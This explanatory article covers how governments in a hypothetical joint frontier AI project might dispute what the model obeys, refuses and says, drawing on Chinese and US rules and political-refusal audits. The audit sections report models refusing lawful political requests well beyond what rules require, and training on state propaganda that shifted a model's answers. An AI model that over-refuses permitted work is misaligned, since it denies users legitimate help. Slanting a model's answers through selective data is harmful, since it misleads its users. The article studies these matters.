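# Disputes between member states over what a jointly built frontier AI should obey and value

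## What would a joint AI project have to agree on?

In a joint AI project, several governments fund, own and oversee the development of one frontier AI, which is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. Each government with a formal say is a member state. The member state with the largest share of votes, computing power or staff is the lead state, and it usually hosts the project too. No such project exists as of December 2026, though researchers have published designs for one and some European governments have begun to pool computers for more modest purposes.

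Members of a joint AI project would have to agree on who pays, where to build the facilities, and who may see secret information. Governments settled similar questions long ago for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. Members of an AI project would also have to agree on how the AI should treat its users, a question those projects didn't raise. The AI would answer questions and carry out tasks for millions of people, and the governments may well disagree about how it should do so.

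There is no joint project to observe, so evidence about such disputes has to come from related sources: published designs for such projects, the rules that states already impose on AI models, the records of international bodies and joint weapons programs, bargaining theory, and machine-learning experiments. Each is an imperfect analogy for a joint AI project.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

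A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, begins with general training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, split it into fragments called tokens, and have the model repeatedly guess the next token. After each round, they slightly adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve later guesses. The Italian company Domyn used 13 trillion tokens even for a small model with 4 billion parameters, according to 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*. This stage produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but can do little else. If asked for a leaflet, it may write one, or it may write more requests, because its training text also includes lists of requests.

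A government could already press its demands when the developers choose the training data, by asking them to leave out certain books and news sites, add more text in its own language, or include its official histories. The effects of such demands are diffuse. Nobody can predict with much precision what a model will do differently after the developers drop a given set of sources, and reversing the decision means paying for some of the training again.

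The next stage is post-training, which teaches a base model how to behave, which requests to decline and what to prioritize. Developers train the model on sample conversations that contain good answers. They then have it write several answers to the same request, ask human raters or another model to pick the best, and adjust the parameters to make similar answers more likely. A government could ask to supply some of the raters or to write their instructions. Either would matter, because raters from different countries may disagree about which of two answers on a border dispute is better.

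Developers have to define "better", and they increasingly do so before post-training starts, in a document called a behavior specification. OpenAI calls its version a "Model Spec" and Anthropic calls its version a "constitution". Governments would find this document the most natural thing to bargain over, because diplomats have long practice in negotiating texts. Training on the document makes the described conduct likely, but the model does not execute it like a program, and only testing can show how likely the conduct is. A member state could win its clause in the negotiation and still receive a model that sometimes does not follow it.

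After training, the operator of a service can start every conversation with standing instructions to the model, such as to answer only questions about tax. The operator can also add filters, which are separate programs that inspect a request or a finished answer and can block it. Both are cheap and quick to change, and both can differ from country to country. A government with jurisdiction over the local operator can demand them without holding a seat on any board. A behavior layer is whatever developers or operators add to a shared base model to set its conduct in one jurisdiction, whether further training, standing instructions or output filters.

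Members share the general training, and they also share the specification and post-training unless they agree to make separate versions. One government's preference about any of these shared parts can shape the model every member uses, so disputes within a joint project seem most likely to centre on them.

### The target and the technique

The alignment target is what the developers try to make an AI obey and value. The techniques used to reach it (the choice of data, the raters, the tests) are separate, although people call both "alignment".

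Agreeing on what a model should do and building a model that does it are separate problems. Even if the techniques worked perfectly and the model did exactly what its specification described, the member states would still have to decide what to write in it, so a treaty that promises an "aligned" AI leaves open what the AI is to be aligned with. If all of them signed the same text on the first day, the engineers could still fail to produce a model that follows it, and in a very capable system that failure might be a catastrophe for every signatory.

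The choice of target and the training meant to instill it affect each other. A target such as "respect human dignity" gives raters little to grade by, while one made of many thousands of national rules may be more than post-training can reliably instill. When the finished model does something that one member dislikes, that member may also be unable to tell whether the engineering failed or the lead state's staff quietly adjusted the model. This is an inference from how training works, since no government has yet been in this position. But a ministry that already distrusts its partners would have little reason to assume that the cause was an engineering failure.

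### Four decisions and one leaflet

What a joint AI should obey and value is too broad a question to negotiate as a whole, so member states would have to agree on four narrower ones: whom the AI obeys, what it refuses, what it says on disputed questions, and what it does when no instruction applies. A single request can raise all four. For example, a user in one member state might ask the AI to draft a leaflet inviting people to join a political party that the state's courts have banned but that is legal in a neighboring member state.

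This dispute could plausibly arise among democracies alone. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned two parties in the 1950s, and South Korea's Constitutional Court dissolved the Unified Progressive Party in 2014. In the United States, constitutional protections of speech and association would make a similar ban very hard to sustain. One of the designs described below has all three countries as founding members.

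The member states would have to agree on the AI's principals, the people or bodies whose instructions the developers build it to follow. In the leaflet case, the possible principals conflict. The user wants the text. The firm that runs the service has left a standing instruction to help with any lawful writing. The interior ministry wants the AI to decline and to pass on the user's name. The project's board, on which the ministry's government holds one seat, has issued no instruction. The specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish put the company first, then the businesses that build on its model, then users. A joint project has to put something in the company's place. That could be the board, the lead state, or each government for people on its own soil, though the last option leaves open what happens when the user is an exile living in a neighboring country.

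The members would have to decide separately which requests the AI should refuse no matter who makes them. Company specifications include a short list of such requests, including help toward mass-casualty weapons. A member state could ask to add the propaganda of banned parties. The members would then have to decide where that ban stops, since a teacher may want a specimen leaflet for a history lesson and a journalist may want a real one translated. German law makes it a crime to distribute the propaganda of certain banned parties, but exempts teaching, research and reporting. The members would also have to agree on how the AI explains a refusal. It can name the rule, which may embarrass the government that asked for it, or give a vague excuse, which misleads the user.

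If the user leaves out the leaflet and only asks whether the ban was justified, the answer can't lead to anything dangerous, and a list of forbidden tasks won't help the AI write it. The AI has to call the party something, and "extremist organization", "opposition party" and "dissolved association" each suggest a view of the ban. Declining to comment also takes a side, at least in the view of a government that regards the matter as closed. Demands for ideological conformity would mostly concern what the AI says about disputed questions like this one.

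The hardest thing to agree on is probably how the AI should handle cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose it is running a print shop's order queue overnight when a customer uploads a leaflet for a political party that is legal today but that a court may ban next week. The shop owner's instructions cover only paper sizes and late payment. The AI could print the job, hold it until the owner wakes up, refuse it, or notify the authorities. No specification can list every such case, so developers try to train general priorities that fill the gaps, such as a leaning toward caution, deference to the authorities, or individual liberty. As AI systems carry out longer tasks alone, more of their conduct depends on these leanings. Diplomats cannot review them line by line the way they could review a list of refusals.

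The four decisions can also substitute for one another. A government that fails to get a refusal onto the agreed list could ask for its ministries to rank above ordinary users, then have them instruct the AI to refuse. If that fails too, it could press for the AI to lean toward local law in general. A partial agreement, such as one that settles the list of refusals but not the ranking of principals, therefore settles less than it seems to.

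### Two designs on paper

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out an early and ambitious plan for a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work, though definitions vary.) Its signatories would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation and have cloud-computing providers enforce the ban. The suggested threshold was 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, far fewer than companies now use to train a frontier model. The consortium would focus on safety, maintain high security and share the benefits among all its members. The three researchers imagined powerful states such as the United States and China championing it, with an early and credible promise that every other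 country could take part. They set aside whether this was politically feasible.

That membership would bring together about as wide a range of political values as exists. Yet where the proposal mentions values, it treats them mainly as an engineering matter. It lists "value alignment" last among the "fundamental technical problems" for outside safety researchers, after formal proofs that a system will stay within bounds. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to start with models no more capable than existing ones, make them provably safe, and then expand slowly or stop. The first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such systems would not have to answer questions about banned parties, so starting with them would postpone the dispute for some years, until the project moved on to general-purpose systems.

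The philosopher William MacAskill offered a more detailed design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. Its stated aim is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilizing uses of it. Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are included because the world's chip supply depends on them. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely,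 and China could join later as a non-founding member. He concedes that such a restricted group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project that would give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the rest from day to day. Those decisions include alignment targets (which MacAskill describes as "fundamental aspects of the 'model spec'"), the release of model weights, and deployment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes but would still need wider consent on these decisions. At least one published design therefore treats the AI's conduct as something for governments to settle among themselves. Governments could still disagree about which aspects are fundamental. A rule about leaflets for banned parties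 could be classed as a fundamental aspect of the specification or as a detail of implementation, and a government may favor whichever classification gives it more say.

MacAskill also drafted a treaty in plain English, with a preamble that commits the project to "safe, secure and beneficial" AGI and defines each word. "Safe" means that developers have tested the models extensively to minimize the risk of losing control of them, and that the models cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans such as new bioweapons. "Secure" means that even a state cannot steal the models, and that nobody can realistically turn them into unsafe ones. Only "beneficial" is relevant to the leaflet, because it includes helping to protect individual rights. A German official and an American official could both sign the preamble and still disagree in good faith about a party ban. The German could argue that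 the ban protects individual rights against people who would abolish them, and the American could argue that it violates those rights.

Under this plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. The contractor would already have experience with its own specification, so the member governments would probably amend a company's text rather than write one from scratch. Forethought presents the whole design as work in progress, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

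### The nearest things that exist

On 2 December 2026 France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris, with the support of the European Commission. According to the news site Libnanews, the French presidency puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, some of it in kind. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, account for €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years, enough to run about 11,400 graphics processors continuously.

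The initiative is fairly close to a joint project in its legal form, but differs from one in scale and purpose. The states plan a consortium to pool their computing capacity. The consortium would be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, so governments would jointly own the body that does the research. MacAskill, extending current trends, expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, roughly a thousand times the cost of the initiative's entire first phase. The founders want research on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, rather than one frontier model. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* likewise reports a laboratory meant to go beyond today's language models, whereas Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris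 în proiecte*, relaying the news agency AFP, describes a public-private effort to support start-ups.

None of these three accounts mentions an agreed behavior specification. The laboratory had no director at its launch, and Libnanews reports that the founders had not settled the licenses for its results or models. An advisory committee will help choose the leadership, the first lines of research and the rules for sharing public computing time. Its reported tasks do not include deciding how the resulting systems should behave. That may be reasonable for now, since a model that predicts how a stack of boxes will fall is unlikely to do much that a government would object to.

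EUROPA is closer to a frontier model but less of a joint project. In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition for a single consortium to train an AI with at least 400 billion parameters. The prize was up to 2.5 percent of the capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing network, for one year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The winner, announced in June, was a consortium led by Domyn that includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organization. 葉 reports a planned size of about 500 billion parameters. Training had begun by late October, and Domyn intended to present the model the following June, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026).

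Public bodies supply the machines, but the entry conditions in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) required a private company to lead. The published terms describe no procedure for EU governments to vote on what the model does. Public statements about the project mention values in general language. Applicants had to commit to "European values" and the EU's AI Act, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised in the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) that Europe could match the best "while staying true to our values", and Domyn (2026) spoke of infrastructure that reflects Europe's knowledge, languages and values. None of these announcements names a behavior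 specification, and the phrase "European values" would not help a rater grade two answers about the banned party.

The consortium may not need one that every government accepts, because the competition requires open weights, meaning anyone will be able to download the finished parameters. A ministry that dislikes EUROPA's answer about the leaflet can then, given enough computing power, train its own copy to answer differently. Members of a joint project like MAGIC or MacAskill's would not have that option, because the main aim of such a project is to keep the weights from leaking.

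## What do governments already require AI models to say?

Several governments already have written rules about what language models should and should not say. If they took part in a joint project, their negotiators would probably start from these rules, since a minister could hardly sign a behavior specification that breaks them. China's rules are unusually detailed. The United States has attached political conditions to the models its agencies buy.

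### China's list of risks and its tests

China's basic rules for public AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", according to the translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). These values, the Communist Party's official twelve, include patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. Providers may not offer content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, so much of the list would look familiar to other governments. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter. Regulators can order a provider to suspend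 its service and can take technical measures against services from abroad.

The Interim Measures do not specify how a developer would prove any of this. National standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out the measurements. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The Chinese word translated as "safety" can also mean "security". The standard lists 31 risks, of which eight are violations of the core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

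The first checks concern training data. Before collecting data from a source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or a public dataset, the developer examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. A second sample, taken after collection, must meet the same limit. Because the limit applies to whole sources, a developer might have to exclude all of a foreign news site that often covers Chinese dissidents, including its football reports and recipes. The developer then filters the remaining data. Under the test method in Appendix B of the standard, a human tester reads at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent of them must be clean.

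To test the model's answers, the developer writes at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political and discrimination risk, and updates them every month. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

Under China's refusal rule, a model has to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". To test this, the developer prepares 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second. The second group has to include questions about China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs". To satisfy Beijing, a jointly built AI would therefore have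 to discuss China's political system in acceptable terms rather than decline to discuss China.

The "T" in the standard's number means the standard is recommended rather than binding, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. But companies have good reason to comply. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, explained how a May 2024 draft fitted into the licensing process. Developers run the tests themselves and submit their question banks, keyword lists and labeling rules to the authorities, who run their own tests before launch. Provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires. The Chinese technology company NetEase advises its customers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed mandatory registration,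 according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public there. China could therefore take part in a joint project for years before its content rules applied, and they would start to matter when someone proposed a public launch there.

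### American rules for what agencies buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism in DEI. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

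The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to write both principles into every new contract for a language model. Vendors must supply basic documentation and a channel for complaints about biased answers. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and the order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. Unlike the Chinese standard, the memorandum sets no pass rate. It lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

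An agency that wants more assurance can ask the vendor about its standing instructions, its filters and any training it did outside the United States. It can also ask which changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulation. Asking is optional, and the memorandum doesn't prohibit such changes, but the question could be awkward for a joint project. If Germany or South Korea had won a clause in the specification because of its domestic law, an American procurement officer could ask for a list of such clauses, and a member of Congress could then ask why a federal agency was paying for them. It is unclear whether a clause that the members agreed by treaty would count as compliance with a foreign regulation.

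The Department of Energy has already written its contract clause. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines a neutral model as one whose default behavior does not systematically favor or disfavor "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, where feasible with pairs of prompts that differ only in political direction. The department can withhold payment if they fail to fix a problem within a set period. The clause currently excludes the contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories, which are among the more plausible hosts for a joint project.

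The government sets these terms as a customer. The order acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate private models, so a company can sell the public a model that agencies may not buy. National security systems are also exempt, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

### Europe, India and Turkey

The European Union regulates general-purpose models without prescribing political answers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to document how they built a model and what they designed it to optimize for, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A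 recital of the Act also mentions illegal, false or discriminatory content as a possible systemic risk, and a regulator could use that as a basis for rules on what models say. For now, Europe's stricter rules on speech come from national laws, such as Germany's law against propaganda for banned parties.

A single chatbot answer can quickly lead a government to make demands. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had characterized policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. An Indian minister said this violated the country's rules for online platforms. On 1 March the IT ministry advised platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable models to the public, and to ensure that their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Turkey acted without needing a rule about AI.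 In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some output of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after it had insulted President Erdoğan. Member states with similar laws could make such demands even if they had never written an AI policy.

### How models answer in practice

Audits give some idea of how government demands affect a model's answers, but none can trace an answer to a particular rule.

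Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models, including four from China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four from American companies. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests about China, 24.0 percent about the foreign democracy and 28.5 percent about the invented place. Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city but steered the user toward official channels when the cities were Chinese.

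The Chinese models also refused 59.7 percent of requests that involved mobilizing other people, compared with 32.6 percent of those that only expressed a view. They refused 53.7 percent of mobilization requests even when the mobilization supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that only criticized a government and involved no organizing. That is hard to reconcile with a standard that requires models to answer everything that isn't obviously extreme. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell criticism from mobilization by asking them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four labeled criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2 percent of the time. One explanation the researchers consider is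 that a company risks more by answering a forbidden question than by refusing a permitted one. If that's right, a narrow clause that one government wins in a joint specification may lead the model to refuse much more than the clause forbids, and the other members would have to accept those refusals.

This audit supports only limited conclusions. When the researchers compared political requests with other harmful ones, they found no statistically significant difference in selectivity between the Chinese and American groups, and the estimated difference vanished when they left out two permissive American models. The gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy was also much smaller when the requests were in Chinese. In Chinese, the models often gave vague or heavily qualified answers instead of refusing, which an inspector who counts only refusals would miss. Such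 answers made up 23 percent of their responses to political requests in Chinese, compared with about 2 percent in English.

An earlier comparison, Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), also found outright refusals in Chinese. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, refusal rates for the Chinese models ranged from 10 percent (ChatGLM) to 60 percent (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. None of the other models exceeded 2.8 percent. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Most of these models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The differences were much smaller on less sensitive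 subjects, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were just weaker. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests the Measures may have made models more restrictive, but one model is limited evidence.

American models have a version of the same problem. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the American models refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. *An Export We Don't Want* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern among ten commercial models. They refused to write political criticism in 34 percent of cases for five countries that punish it, and in 14 percent for five countries that don't. The Board sent the requests from an Australian internet address, and the laws against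 such criticism apparently applied neither to the user nor to nine of the models.

The averages hide large differences. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, but wrote every flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material. The Board could not determine the cause, according to PBS. The finding still matters for a joint project that would start from a company's existing model, because some members' speech laws may already affect that model's answers without any request from their diplomats.

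### One question under two sets of rules

Suppose a user asks the joint AI, "Is China an autocracy?" The table compares four possible answers under the Chinese and American rules. No regulator has ruled on these answers, so the entries are inferences from the wording of the rules.

| The AI's answer | Chinese standard | US purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, because one party rules and voters cannot replace it | Probably fails, as harm to the national image | Probably passes as truth-seeking |
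| No, China is a "people's democracy" | Passes | Probably fails truth-seeking if the AI presents it as fact |
| The Chinese government calls it a people's democracy, and most political scientists call it an autocracy | Doubtful | Probably passes |
| The AI declines to answer | Fails if the question is one of those about China's system that a model must answer | No explicit ban, but hard to square with truth-seeking |

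No answer clearly passes in both columns. The third comes closest, and diplomats might like it because it attributes each view to someone. But it still tells a Chinese reader that most specialists reject their government's description of itself.

Under the American executive order, a vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the ideological judgments in a model, for example by publishing its specification. A joint AI whose published specification required it to call China a people's democracy might therefore satisfy that principle, but it would still have to meet the order's truth-seeking principle.

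Other demands are easier to combine. Both governments want accurate answers on undisputed facts, and both want developers to explain their data and methods to officials, which the EU also requires. Both prohibit discrimination by race and sex, although they might disagree on the remedy. China's Interim Measures call for steps against discrimination when developers design algorithms and select training data. The American order treats the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs as part of DEI. Engineers who rebalanced a dataset so that the AI no longer assumed every surgeon was a man would probably satisfy the Chinese measures but might have to defend themselves under the American order.

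The rules are also easier to reconcile because they mostly cover different users. The public in Shanghai does not use the systems that an American agency buys, so the AI could in principle answer each group differently. Conflicts remain over what the versions share, above all the training data, because the Chinese limit on sources applies before separate versions exist.

An experiment by Waight and colleagues, published in *Nature* and described by Osmonbekov, shows how much training data can change this answer. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 2, whose training data included little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on news items scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 items, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000, it no longer called China an autocracy and described it as democratic, citing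 the party's concept of people's democracy. Llama 2 is old and small, and adding propaganda at the end of training is different from leaving out foreign sources at the start. Even so, the result makes it risky for the members to treat the choice of data as a technical detail and leave it to the engineers.

### Is neutrality a value-free compromise?

A delegation would probably propose that the AI be neutral, but the American texts suggest that member states would still have much to settle about what the word means. The executive order of July 2025 names one ideology, DEI, as its example of what to avoid. The December memorandum restates the principle without the words "such as DEI". The Energy Department's clause, from the following spring, protects every party, ideology and viewpoint, which on its face includes supporters of DEI. A developer who trained a model to dismiss DEI might please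 the drafters of the executive order but would breach the Energy Department's clause. One administration produced these three versions within a year, so nine governments are unlikely to share a definition by default.

Neutrality also requires someone to decide which claims are ideological and which are factual. Under the order, systemic racism counts as ideological, but a sociologist who studies mortgage lending may regard it as a hypothesis to test with data. Chinese officials could likewise classify the word "autocracy" as ideological. Refusals can also be worded as neutrality. Pan and Xu quote one in which ChatGLM's stated reason was that it could only provide objective information.

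A more promising version would set aside content and require only equal treatment. If the AI writes a flyer against one member's leader, it must write one against any other's. Governments could check this without agreeing about politics, by swapping names in otherwise identical requests, as Liu and colleagues did. They would have to choose the swaps carefully, because a model can be fair between the parties in one country and unfair between countries. Anthropic reports a score of 94 percent on its own test of political even-handedness, according to Osmonbekov, yet Claude Sonnet 4 treated Trump and Xi in opposite ways.

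Equal treatment does not settle the hardest question, which is whether the AI should write flyers against leaders at all. Writing them against every leader and refusing to write any would both count as equal treatment. Thailand, which imprisons people for insulting the king, could hardly accept the first policy, and the United States could hardly accept a blanket refusal. The members would also have to agree on which cases are equal. A German interior ministry would deny that a party banned by the Constitutional Court is comparable to a legal opposition party, while the banned party's exiled supporters would insist that it is. Still, equal treatment would give the members something to bargain with, because a government that wanted protection for its own head of state would have to accept the same protection for everyone else's.

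## Why do states disagree about what an AI should refuse?

Even governments that cannot agree on what makes an AI neutral would nearly all sign a clause saying it should refuse harmful requests, but that clause would give developers little guidance. They would still need to know whether harm means only harm to people, or also harm to a religion, a nation or a head of state. They would also need to know how directly an answer must contribute to harm before the AI should refuse to give it. A recipe for nerve gas contributes very directly, while a joke about a prophet contributes to a riot, if at all, only through the decisions of many other people.

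Treaties give some idea of how far states agree on these points, because governments negotiated them clause by clause and put their objections in writing. But they are an imperfect guide to a behavior specification, because a treaty usually covers what states must make a crime, and a government may want an AI to refuse to say things that the government would never prosecute a person for saying. Voters seem to make the same distinction. Jacob Mchangama, who directs a free-speech think tank, told the journalist Angele Latham that most Americans would let people insult the flag, but far fewer would allow AI-generated content that insults it.

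### Where states nearly agree

States agree most about the sexual abuse of children and about mass-casualty weapons. More than 170 have joined the 2000 UN protocol that requires them to outlaw child sexual abuse material, including the United States, which never ratified the children's rights convention that the protocol supplements. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council unanimously required every state to keep private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

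States still disagree about some cases. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involves no real child, and Japan's law does not cover manga. Members of a joint project would have to decide what the AI may draw or describe when the characters are invented. They could probably adopt the strictest member's rule, because few governments would use bargaining power to defend the material it excludes. Weapons are harder to handle in practice because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask similar questions about a virus, but the members would at least want the same result.

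### Agreement on the word only

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, but did not define them. India had proposed a comprehensive UN convention on terrorism in 1996, and negotiators have still not finished it because they disagree about who falls outside the definition. Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation want to exempt struggles against foreign occupation, and states also dispute whether the acts of regular armed forces can count as terrorism. Even military allies apply the word differently. The United States armed the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria, while Turkey, a fellow NATO member, classed it as a terrorist organization.

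States had more success when they avoided the word "terrorism" and concluded separate treaties on hijacking aircraft, bombing public places and financing attacks. Similarly, member states might find it easier to agree on a specification that lists forbidden acts than on one that forbids "supporting terrorism". But the analogy is loose, because many of the difficult requests to an AI would be for speeches, translations and summaries, which those treaties hardly address.

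Disinformation has no agreed definition either, as the UN Secretary-General noted in a 2022 report. In March of that year, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with penalties of up to 15 years in prison. A Russian and a Dutch delegate could both support a clause against disinformation while each considered the other government's account of the war in Ukraine to be disinformation.

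The UN Convention against Cybercrime suggests that negotiators trying to put such harms into one text may leave some out. Russia, which started the process, proposed offences that included extremism and incitement to subversive activities, but the final text omits them. It covers computer crimes and online exploitation, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. Even then, Iran asked for a vote to delete a paragraph that bars states from using the treaty to suppress human rights, including free expression. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions.

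The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi the following October. The United States did not sign, and a spokesperson told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". According to the encyclopedia entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, critics object that the convention lets each state decide how to protect human rights, including states with a record of abuses. The convention needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. Việt Nam News reported in April 2026 that Vietnam had become only the third state to ratify it, in *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

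### One speech under three definitions

Suppose a student asks the joint AI for a speech to read at a memorial. The memorial honors the fighters of an armed independence movement that bombed an army barracks forty years ago. The student wants the speech to call the fighters heroes, praise the bombing, and argue that the region should still become independent.

An AI that took its definition of harm from American constitutional law would write all of it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The AI would have to refuse if the student wanted the crowd to attack a barracks that evening.

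The European Union's 2017 directive on terrorism sets a lower threshold. It requires member states to criminalize public messages that intentionally incite terrorist offences, including by glorifying past ones, if the message creates a danger that someone will commit such an offence. An AI that followed this definition could write text that mourns the dead and argues for independence, but it would have to judge whether praising the bombing is dangerous, which is hard to do from one request. It might write the praise if the movement dissolved decades ago and decline if the movement still has weapons and recruits.

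If harm includes damage to national unity, as it does in China's Interim Measures, the AI would refuse because the speech calls for independence, even if the movement had never hurt anyone. These results are inferences from legal texts, not rulings. Still, each of the three AIs could plausibly claim to follow a clause against supporting terrorism.

### Open conflict

Governments disagree openly about whether speech about religion or sexuality, insults to the state and hate speech are harmful at all. The main treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, partly reflects this disagreement. Article 19 protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it by law where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, as well as advocacy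 of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. Britain, Australia and New Zealand reserved the right not to pass further laws on the subject, and the Netherlands rejected the duty to ban war propaganda. These five countries, none of which accepted Article 20 in full, are a majority of the nine founding members in MacAskill's design, a relatively like-minded group. All but the Netherlands qualified the article's clause on hatred. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

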